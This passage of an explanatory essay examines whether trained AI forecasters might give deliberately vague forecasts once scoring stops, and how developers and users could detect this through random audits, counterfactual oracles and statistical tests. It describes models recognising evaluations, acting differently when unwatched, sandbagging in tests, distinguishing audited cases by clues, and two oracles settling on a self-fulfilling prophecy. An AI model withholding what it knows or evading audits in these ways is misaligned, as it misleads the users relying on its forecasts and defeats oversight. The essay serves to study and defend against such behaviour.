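Training may have left the model with a fixed mapping from each barometer reading to a forecast. If so, as long as the readings look the same, the forecasts will stay at 80% and 20% after scoring ends, because the score was never one of the model's inputs.

Training could also have given the model an aim that merely coincided with good scores. In an Alignment Forum post on *oracles* (AI systems that only answer questions), Rubi and Johannes give the example of a model that tries to keep its total penalty low over every forecast it will ever make. In training, developers pick the questions, so the model can serve this aim only by answering each one well. After release, it may do better by driving away people with hard questions, as in the earlier example with two groups of users. Another such aim is for earlier forecasts to turn out right. A model with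 this aim forecasts honestly in training, where it can't affect the outcome afterwards, but it would push events toward its forecasts if it could.

Or the model may have learned to forecast well only when its input contains signs that somebody will score the forecast.

| What training produced | Forecasts in training | Forecasts in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A habit | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20%, if the readings look the same |
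| An aim that went along with good scores | 80% or 20% | Depends on the aim |
| A dependence on signs of scoring | 80% or 20% | Possibly 50% every day |

A model that aims at the score itself has no score to gain in the shop, so it has no reason to report 80% rather than 50%. Any outside incentive, however small, then determines what it reports.

### Equal training scores

All of these models have a Brier score of 0.16 in training, and they tie under every other score too, because their training forecasts are identical. The theorem about strictly proper scores gives no reason to expect one of them over another, since it doesn't cover cases that never occur in training. Rubi and Johannes make the same point about forecasts that influence events. Historical training data contain no examples of such influence, so many different policies fit the data perfectly, and nobody can tell from the training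 loss which one the model has learned.

The difference between scored and unscored forecasts can be as obvious as the date. When Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters on past news, every event had already happened. Live questions concern later dates than any question in training, so a model that can read dates has a nearly perfect sign that its forecast can't be scored yet.

Developers can penalize a switch to vague forecasts by including some training cases that look exactly like live ones. If these make up 1% of the training cases, a model that says 50% on them worsens its average Brier score by only 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009. But a training set of 5,120 questions, the size of one of Turtel and colleagues' sets, would include about 51 such cases, more than the roughly 30 needed to distinguish the 80/20 forecaster from one that always says 50%. This works only if the model can't tell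 these cases from live ones.

### Reasons to expect a lasting habit

Ordinary gradient training changes a model's parameters in whatever direction would have improved the scores of the forecasts it has just made, so it works against changes that would worsen today's forecast to make tomorrow's questions easier. It also doesn't favor adding a switch that would change the model's forecasts only outside training. In the formula Marty and colleagues use for simplicity bias, K + N × L, such a switch makes the model's description longer (K) without improving its fit to the data (L).

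Rubi and Johannes use a similar argument to compare a model that simply reports its probabilities with one that works out which report would get the best expected score. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the second then needs a further calculation, which is unnecessary in training because the honest report always gets the best expected score. Rubi and Johannes also think it plausible that models will be myopic by default, meaning that they optimize for only one forecast at a time, but know of no way to guarantee or test for this.

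These arguments are about what forecasting training adds to a model. Before that training starts, a language model has already been trained on much text about exams, audits and persuasion, so it might need to learn little more to become vague when its forecasts aren't scored. The arguments are therefore stronger for a small network trained only on barometer readings.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* first proposed Scientist AI, a forecaster designed to have no aims of its own. The design relies on the consequence-invariant training described earlier. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the forecaster estimates the likely consequences so that separate code can block the patch if the risk is too high.

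The 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues also tries to stop the model from imitating human writing and so picking up human motives. For the newspaper columnist who always writes "50%" whatever the barometer shows, their system would record that the columnist *wrote* "50%" and treat "it will rain tomorrow" as a separate statement with its own probability. The model could then learn why people write vague forecasts without learning to write them itself. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next, which would make it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

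Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out vagueness. They prove that, with enough training, the model will rarely be highly confident when the evidence doesn't support it, but a model that answered 50% to everything would also meet that condition. They acknowledge that the model might reach conclusions in its hidden layers that its answers leave out. The model couldn't be vague if its forecasts converged to the probabilities that its evidence supports, but the paper assumes, rather than proves, that they do so for the questions people ask after release.

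### Reasons to worry

A habit lasts only until somebody retrains the model. Developers often train models on several rewards. Bengio and colleagues single out reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on human raters.

Suppose raters deduct one point whenever a forecast lands on the wrong side of 50%, and nothing for a forecast of exactly 50%. The 80/20 forecaster loses 0.2 points per forecast on average, while one that always says 50% loses nothing. If the developer trains on ratings alone, the model learns to say 50%. If the developer also subtracts the Brier score, honest forecasts score better only when the Brier score has a weight above 0.2/0.09, or about 2.2. The model doesn't need to plan to become vague, because training on these ratings rewards forecasts of 50%. Developers can resist such pressure to some extent. Anthropic reports that its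 model Claude Sonnet 5 shows markedly less *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, than the model before it.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes models that reasoned more and more about grading and monitoring during a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to make them more capable. OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well because it believes it is being watched may stop when it believes it is not.

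OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 54,218 real coding tasks that the company replayed with simulated tools. The new model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 often recognises evaluations but doesn't always say so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that, on most safety evaluations, a model mentions being tested about as often as it does in real use. It adds that a model may notice a test without ever mentioning it.

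*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models for such unspoken awareness. In every model, a simple probe of that activity could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUC above 0.7. A model would therefore have at least some of the information needed to behave differently when it isn't being scored.

A model that has this information may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the new model had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so awareness expressed in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. *EvalDetectBench*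 (2026) points out that a model may instead behave worse in a test if it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

None of these documents concerns forecasting, and no study cited here has observed strategic coarsening by an AI forecaster that wasn't built for it. Tang and colleagues' algorithm coarsens its forecasts to influence users only because they gave it that objective. A related behaviour is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. In one of OpenAI's question-answering tests, the model learns that a high score would block its deployment, and the released version of o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of runs. It withheld what it knew while it was visibly being scored, so the test is closer to a case where an outside stake outweighs the score than to one where scoring ends.

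The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that trained forecasters don't strategically make their forecasts vaguer. A forecaster that does this still passes every calibration check, so researchers are unlikely to discover it by accident.

### Scoring a random share of live forecasts

Developers can keep scoring some forecasts after release. Suppose they score a random share a of live forecasts, and the forecaster can't tell which. If it has an outside stake of u(f), it now maximises the average of

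u(f) + aλf²

so the weight on the score falls from λ to aλ. For a user who acts at 50%, the forecaster merged all cases within 1/√(2λ) of the threshold when every forecast counted. That distance becomes 1/√(2aλ), so an audit of 1% makes the merged band ten times as wide. The table uses λ = 10,000 and true chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Share scored | Merged band | Forecasts merged | User's wrong decisions |
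|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.3–50.7% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 47.8–52.2% | 4.5% | 25.1% |
| 1% | 42.9–57.1% | 14% | 25.5% |
| 0.1% | 27.6–72.4% | 45% | 30.0% |

Audits work better when no cases lie close to the threshold at which the customer acts. The umbrella renter's customer acts at a 30% chance of rain, and the days have either a 20% or an 80% chance. The renter stops giving both kinds of day the same forecast once the average weight on the score exceeds about 16.7. With λ = 10,000, scoring one forecast in 600 gives roughly that weight and is enough.

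If developers control the penalty, they can divide it by the audit rate. Under a 1% audit with a hundredfold penalty, the forecaster has the same average incentive as if every forecast were scored. But the larger penalty doesn't produce evidence any faster. At that audit rate, it takes 3,000 live forecasts to collect the 30 scored ones that would expose a merger of 80% and 20%, and a million to collect the 10,000 that would expose a merger of 48% and 52%.

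An audit gives the forecaster an incentive only if developers keep training it on the scores or it has learned to aim for good ones. If it forecasts out of fixed habit and developers no longer train it, the audit won't change its forecasts, but it can show whether they have got worse.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster cannot recognise the audited cases. Suppose developers audit 1% of forecasts, and some clue appears in 90% of the audited cases and 10% of the others. Out of 10,000 forecasts, 8,920 lack the clue, and only 10 of those are audited. The chance of an audit without the clue is therefore about 0.11%, and with λ = 10,000 the forecaster merges all probabilities between 29% and 71%. With the clue, the chance is 8.3% and the band narrows to 47.6% to 52.4%. Developers who looked only at the audited cases would see mostly the narrow band.

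A simple precaution is to choose the audited cases at random after the forecaster has answered, so that the question can't contain a clue about whether it will be audited. Developers then also don't have to build convincing imitations of real use, which is difficult. When OpenAI showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of a task and asked it to pick the real one, the judge model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

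### Questions that nobody can score

Drawing lots doesn't help with questions that have no outcome to score, and the forecaster can often recognise these from the question alone. Some resolve decades after the model is retired. Others concern a person's private intentions, or what would have happened if a hospital had chosen another treatment. λ is zero for such questions, so in the example with the 50% threshold, the merged band covers every probability. The forecaster therefore says 50% every time, and the user always acts.

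Users can sometimes create an outcome to score a forecast against. Hudson describes research in which a decision-maker gets accurate forecasts about every action by choosing at random, with at least a small chance of taking each one. If a hospital withheld extra care from a random 1% of patients, it could score the forecasts of what happens without that care. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking very bad actions, and that rare actions require a lot of training data.

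Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest a gentler version for questions such as which research project will succeed. The user funds the project that the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. That judgement can be subjective.

For distant events, Rubi and Johannes mention chaining short forecasts together. One way is to ask the model now what its forecast will be next year, and score its answer on the squared difference from the forecast it then gives. If next year's forecast will be honest, the best answer now is the probability that today's evidence supports. But a vague later forecast also rewards vagueness in earlier ones. If the model will say 50% next year whatever it has learned by then, its best answer now is 50% too.

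Bengio and colleagues would train the model on unobservable statements indirectly. When someone writes that a claim is true, the model has to consider the claim's truth as one possible reason they wrote it. The probability it gives the claim then affects how well it explains the data, so training can correct that probability. They also note that a statement such as "given this dataset, the probability of the claim is below 30%" is mathematically true or false even if nobody ever observes whether the claim is true. Both ideas depend on the model connecting statements about hidden facts with the right evidence, which they present as an assumption that developers have to test.

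### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Audits can also give a forecaster that gains from its audit scores an incentive to make events more predictable, because live forecasts can change outcomes. Training on past events removes this incentive because those outcomes are already fixed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* keeps the live scoring but removes the influence. With a small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, an event they call an *erasure*. An automated process waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said. If I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score (here, higher is better), the reward is

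R = I × S

The oracle therefore does best to report the probability of the event *given that nobody reads the answer*. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two parallel worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward comes from the second, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones. Profits generally ended up 30% above the public forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

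Such an error can be welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. If an oracle forecasts a 60% chance of a bank run assuming nobody reads the forecast, the bank can read it and act to make the run less likely. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the simplified world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers. The forecasts are then only as accurate as that simplified world.

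The design removes the oracle's reason to manipulate events to improve its score, but it doesn't remove an outside stake the oracle might have acquired in another way. Suppose the oracle gains u(f) whenever people read its answer, and designers hide a fraction a of its answers. It then maximises the average of (1 − a)u(f) + aλf², so the score's weight relative to u(f) is aλ/(1 − a). With 1% of answers hidden, that weight is 0.0101λ, almost exactly the same as under an ordinary 1% audit. The merged band is therefore again about ten times as wide.

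It matters just as much that the oracle can't recognise an erasure in advance. In the discussion of *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, one commenter divides the oracle's work into "training" episodes, in which an automated system computes the reward, and "use" episodes, in which people read the answer and the oracle learns nothing. An oracle that could tell them apart would have no score-based reason to answer well in a use episode, where every answer gets zero reward, though it might still do so out of habit.

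The method also limits what people may do after an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might expect this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think that users who want an answer would ask a second oracle anyway, perhaps in different words. They also describe two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but expects people to read the other's. If each takes the other's forecast into account, the two can settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though neither can influence the cases in which it is scored.

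## Can a user tell a vague forecast from honest ignorance?

A user who hears "50%" every morning may have a forecaster with no instruments, or one that hides what its barometer shows. Most users can't change how developers trained the forecaster or look inside it. They have its forecasts, the outcomes and whatever else they happen to know. (The calculations in this section are original working unless the text credits them to a source.)

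### What calibration and scores leave open

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where rainy and dry days strictly alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on each rainy day and 0% on each dry day, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, so a calibration test can't tell them apart.

The Brier score separates Foster and Hart's two forecasters, giving the first 0 and the second 0.25. But a user who has only the second forecaster, and nothing to compare its score with, can't tell whether anyone could do better. If rain were a fair coin flip, nobody could get below 0.25 in the long run. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make the same point about a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15, whose probabilities could be close to the best possible or far from it.

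### A better-informed rival

One option is to find a second forecaster with more information. Holzmann and Eulert compare the scores of two such forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test. For each resolved question, the user subtracts the rival's score from the forecaster's. With N questions, the test statistic is

T = √N × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

A large positive T means the rival's forecasts contain information missing from the forecaster's. The test is one-sided because, for ideal forecasters, extra information can't make the expected score worse.

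Take the financial platform that announces 15% or 85% when the true chance is 5% or 95%, and a rival that reports the true chances. On the days with a 15% announcement, the rival's advantage in Brier score is as follows:

| True chance | Share of these days | Advantage if the market is high | Advantage if it is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8/9 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 1/9 | 0.72 | −0.88 |

The average advantage is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.233. The days with an 85% announcement give the same figures by symmetry. The expected difference reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.233/0.08)² ≈ 34 questions. Smaller mergers take far longer to find:

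| Chances the evidence supports | Announced | Average difference | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 15% or 85% | 0.08 | 0.233 | 34 |
| 1% or 5% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.0068 | 1,150 |
| 48% or 52% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 10,000 |

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. With 34 questions, the observed difference exceeds two standard errors only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many questions. The questions also have to be independent. Ten questions that depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one.

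Sometimes extra information improves a forecast's score so little that even a very long record doesn't help a user tell whether the forecaster used it. Holzmann and Eulert simulated forecasts of financial risk, with and without knowledge of recent daily returns. A significance test clearly detected the difference for horizons of one day to two weeks. For a horizon of one quarter, the difference was not significant even in a simulated series of 100,000 days, because knowing the recent returns improved the score by only 1–2%.

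The theory assumes that both forecasters use their information almost perfectly. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated a case where one of them doesn't, using 10,000 products whose lifetime is the sum of three stages. One forecaster knows how long the first stage lasted and forecasts the rest correctly. The other knows how long the first two lasted but expects the third to last three times its true average. The better-informed forecaster loses under the continuous ranked probability score (1.001 against 0.949) and wins under the log score (1.429 against 1.858), and both differences are statistically significant. So a forecaster that beats a rival may still be leaving something out.

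The rival's advantage also depends on what users do with the forecasts. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the *informativeness gap* as the most that any user could gain by switching from one forecaster to the other, when the outcome changes the payoff of each action by at most 1. The gap can be estimated from forecasts and outcomes alone, even when both forecasters are miscalibrated. By the paper's formula, the gap between the 80/20 forecaster and one that always says 50% is 0.30. For a forecaster that says 48% or 52%, the gap is 0.02, which is 50 times the Brier loss from merging those forecasts into 50%. A merger that barely affects the score can therefore noticeably reduce the payoff of the user it hurts most.

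Even a clear win for the rival shows only that the forecaster's announcements lack something. The forecaster may not have had the rival's data, or may have had it and failed to see what it meant.

### Side evidence

The rival doesn't have to be better overall. An honest rival that says 80% or 20% has a Brier score of 0.16 and loses to the platform's 0.1275, yet it may still know something that the platform's announcements leave out. A more direct test is to collect all the cases with the same forecast and check whether the outcomes still vary with some other piece of evidence. If the forecaster had the evidence and reported everything it knew, they shouldn't:

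P(rain | forecast, evidence) = P(rain | forecast)

Suppose the user records the wind direction each morning, then looks at the days when the forecast gave a 50% chance of rain. If it rained on 80% of those days with a west wind and on 20% of the others, the forecasts left out information that the wind direction provides. The same check works with anything else the user can record, including a rival's forecasts.

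This test also needs less data. If the evidence separates the 48% days from the 52% days, the difference in rain frequency reaches two standard errors after about 2,500 days, instead of the 10,000 needed for the score comparison. The score comparison needs more because it tests whether the rival's forecasts are better to use as they stand, while this test checks only whether the evidence predicts anything.

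*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses a test of this kind in the opposite direction, to check whether emergency physicians' decisions to hospitalise patients help predict outcomes even after accounting for the recorded data that a standard risk score uses. If they do, the physicians know something that the records don't contain. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers' actions.

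A suspicious user could apply the same idea to the umbrella rental shop. If the shop puts out more umbrellas on the wetter of the days it gave a 50% chance of rain, then its stock predicts rain better than its forecasts do. This is stronger evidence than the wind because it shows that somebody at the shop had the information, though it doesn't show that the forecasting model had it.

One easy way to accuse an honest forecaster by mistake is to treat similar forecasts as identical. If a user groups together all forecasts from 50% to 100%, the outcomes will vary within the group simply because the forecasts do. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect.

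A user can also go wrong by trying too many splits. Suppose the chance of rain really is 80% on each of 100 days, and the user divides them into 20 groups of five. The groups' rain frequencies will differ by chance, and their average squared distance from the overall frequency will be about 0.16 × 19/100 = 0.03. That is three times the real loss from merging 70% and 90%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore choose the groups using one half of the data, measure the differences on the other half, and subtract the amount expected from chance alone.

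With these precautions, they examined 15 image classifiers. On unusual pictures such as paintings, toys and tattoos, most of the classifiers gave the same confidence to groups of images with clearly different success rates, and recalibration didn't help. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers lost little or no information in this way. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern. It lost information on topics it hadn't been trained on, but no loss was detected on familiar ones. Nobody had given these models an incentive to give vague forecasts, but their outputs still left out information where their training had prepared them least.

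The test finds only differences that the user thought to look for. A user can widen the search by requiring *multicalibration*, which is calibration within each of many, possibly overlapping, groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this to programs that estimate whether a language model's answer contains a problem such as a hallucination or a safety violation. A forecaster that says 50% every day fails if one of the groups is "days with a west wind". But a forecaster can pass and still give the same forecast for days that differ only in its private barometer readings.

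### Calibeating

If a forecaster is miscalibrated, a poor score may reflect badly chosen numbers instead of missing information. Foster and Hart describe a simple way to remove the first problem, which they call *calibeating*:

1. Keep a separate tally for each forecast value, such as 20% or 80%.
2. When the forecaster announces a value, look up how often it rained on the earlier days with that value.
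3. Use that frequency as your own forecast. (The first time a value appears, use any number.)
4. Once the outcome is known, add it to the tally.

The earlier forecaster has its numbers backwards, so the user soon finds from the tally that it rains on about 80% of the "20%" days. The user then forecasts about 80% on those days, and the Brier score falls from 0.52 toward 0.16.

In general, the user's long-run score is at least as good as the forecaster's *refinement score*, which is the score it would have had with the best possible number attached to each group of days. The user has to rely on past frequencies instead of the final ones. If a forecast comes up n times, this adds at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n to the user's total penalty, which grows only like the logarithm of n. With N different forecast values over t days, Foster and Hart's bound on the average cost is

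(N/t) × (ln(t/N) + 1)

For two values and 1,000 days, this is 0.014. For all 101 whole percentages over the same period, it is 0.33, which guarantees almost nothing, and the user needs 100,000 days to bring it down to 0.008. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibeating Made Simple* that no method can make the corresponding total over t days grow more slowly than in proportion to N log(t/N).

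The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecaster, even one that is trying to defeat the user. But the user can't be sure of doing better than the refinement score. If the forecaster says 50% every day, the user has only one tally and ends up forecasting about 50% too. The earlier trick of swapping the 20% and 80% labels halfway through also weakens the guarantee, because it then rains on half of the days with each label and the refinement score is 0.25.

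Calibeating is more useful for finding missing information when the user adds another source, such as wind direction. Foster and Hart's method works with any labels, not just probabilities, so the user can keep a tally for each combination of forecast and wind direction. If predictions based on these tallies score clearly better than predictions based on tallies for the forecast alone, wind direction contains information that the forecast leaves out. The user makes each prediction before learning the outcome, so splitting the days into pointless groups makes the score slightly worse. A better score in this version is therefore less likely to be due to luck.

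Combined tallies can also reveal information that no single source contains. In the earlier example, it rains exactly when two instruments show the same colour. If one forecaster announces the first colour and another the second, four tallies, one for each pair of colours, are enough to learn the rule, and the Brier score approaches 0. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten forecasters that each use 11 values produce about 26 billion combinations. Chen, Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate tallies for each forecaster and shifting weight toward whichever does best. The extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, but the method guarantees only the refinement score of the best one, so it could miss the rule about matching colours.

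Replacing the Brier score with another bounded proper score doesn't make calibration a test for vagueness. Foster and Hart (2025) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster that is calibrated by the Brier measure in the long run is also calibrated under every bounded proper score.

Calibeating a forecaster under the Brier score doesn't guarantee calibeating it under the spherical score. In one example, two forecasters give the chance of rain on each of ten days. The first always says 80% or 20%. The second says 100% on two days, 0% on two and 50% on six. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.16, where lower is better) but a slightly worse spherical score. It never rains on the days when the first says 20% and the second says 50%, so the second isn't using information contained in the first one's forecasts.

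Foster and Hart solve this by requiring calibration within every combination of the two forecasts. They prove that a partly randomised procedure can achieve this and then match the first forecaster's refinement under all bounded proper scores at once, up to an error that the user can make as small as they like.

The simple tallies do the same for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, but they can fail under one that jumps. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the user forecasts 50% on the first day and the past frequency of rain after that. The forecast is then 50% before each dry day and below 50% before each wet one. If the rule counts 50% or more as a forecast of rain and gives a penalty point for each wrong forecast, the user gets a point every day, while a constant forecast would get one only every other day. These results don't cover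 the log score because it isn't bounded, but *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) gives a single algorithm that works for the log score, the Brier score and all the smooth ones.

### The same model without a stake

The user can also compare a model's own forecasts in different settings. Suppose the umbrella shop's model forecasts 50% every day for customers, but 80% or 20% for the same mornings when someone asks about them as part of a weather archive. The archive forecasts then serve as the better-informed rival, and about 30 resolved days are enough to show the difference. Unlike an outside rival's forecasts, they also show that the model could have given customers the more detailed forecasts.

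Some versions of this test don't require knowing the outcomes. An honest forecaster gives the same probability to a user who acts at 30% as to one who acts at 50%. In the earlier example with a weight of 100 on the score, a strategic forecaster reported 50% to a user who acts at 50% whenever the probability was between about 43% and 57%. For an event with a 45% chance, it would report 50% to that user and 45% to the one who acts at 30%.

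A language model's answers vary between attempts, so the user has to repeat each question. If the answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the user needs 32 answers in each setting for a five-point shift to reach two standard errors. The user should compare the answers question by question, because a calibrated forecaster lowers the forecasts above the threshold and raises those below it, so the average over all questions doesn't move.

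A user can also vary the evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) compares a model's confidence on the same problem when the model is given different parts of the evidence. It splits the error into two parts: how far the confidence is off on average for each problem, and how far its changes between sets of evidence differ from the changes in the actual success rate. Calibration limits only the first. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% without a barometer reading and 80% with a low one. A model that gives 50% both times has not used the reading, and the user can see this without knowing anything else about the weather.

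These comparisons work only if the model has the same evidence in both settings and has nothing to gain in the second. A model that recognises the test might be equally vague in both, so random audits of live forecasts are harder to evade. Researchers with access to the network can also compare the model's forecast with one obtained by probing its internal state.

A difference between the settings still doesn't establish intent. A language model might write vaguer forecasts for a shop because shopkeepers in its training text wrote that way. Developers may also have added a step that adjusts the forecasts after the model produces them. Feng and colleagues tested six common methods for improving calibration and found that several often made language models' forecasts less useful for decisions, even when they reduced calibration error. If the vagueness varies with each customer's threshold,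 accident is a less likely explanation, but training on those customers' ratings could have produced the pattern without the model planning it.

### What a user who knows less can establish

Suppose it rains on a random half of all days in each of two towns. In the first, nothing measurable predicts the rain, and the forecaster honestly says 50%. In the second, the forecaster also says 50%, but has a private barometer that shows whether each day's chance of rain is 80% or 20%. If the barometer is unrelated to anything users can see other than the rain, the users' records look the same in both towns. Any test based on those records is equally likely to flag either forecaster, so a test that rarely flags the honest one will rarely catch the other.

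A user can check whether a vague forecast leaves out information only by using a source the forecaster doesn't control, such as a rival forecaster, a wind gauge, or questions put to the model when it has no stake in the answers. These sources can prove that information is missing and show roughly how much it would improve the score, but they can't prove that the forecast is complete, because further evidence might reveal another omission.

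A forecaster's Brier score does limit how much the information it leaves out could be worth. The score can't fall below 0, so that information can't improve the expected score by more than its current value. If a forecaster's Brier score averages 0.02, even perfect information would improve it by only 0.02. This is reassuring for questions with predictable answers, but the limit rules out nothing when the average score is 0.25.

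The user can't infer a motive from any of these numbers. A forecaster may have left out a feature unintentionally, because its network had no room for it, stopped learning it, or never encountered a case where it mattered. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, it does the same harm to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and adding the wind direction to the forecast recovers some of the missing information. The motive matters more for later forecasts, because a forecaster that overlooked the wind will go on overlooking it, while one whose goal is to rent out umbrellas has a reason to start giving the same forecast for days that differ in something the user still can't see.
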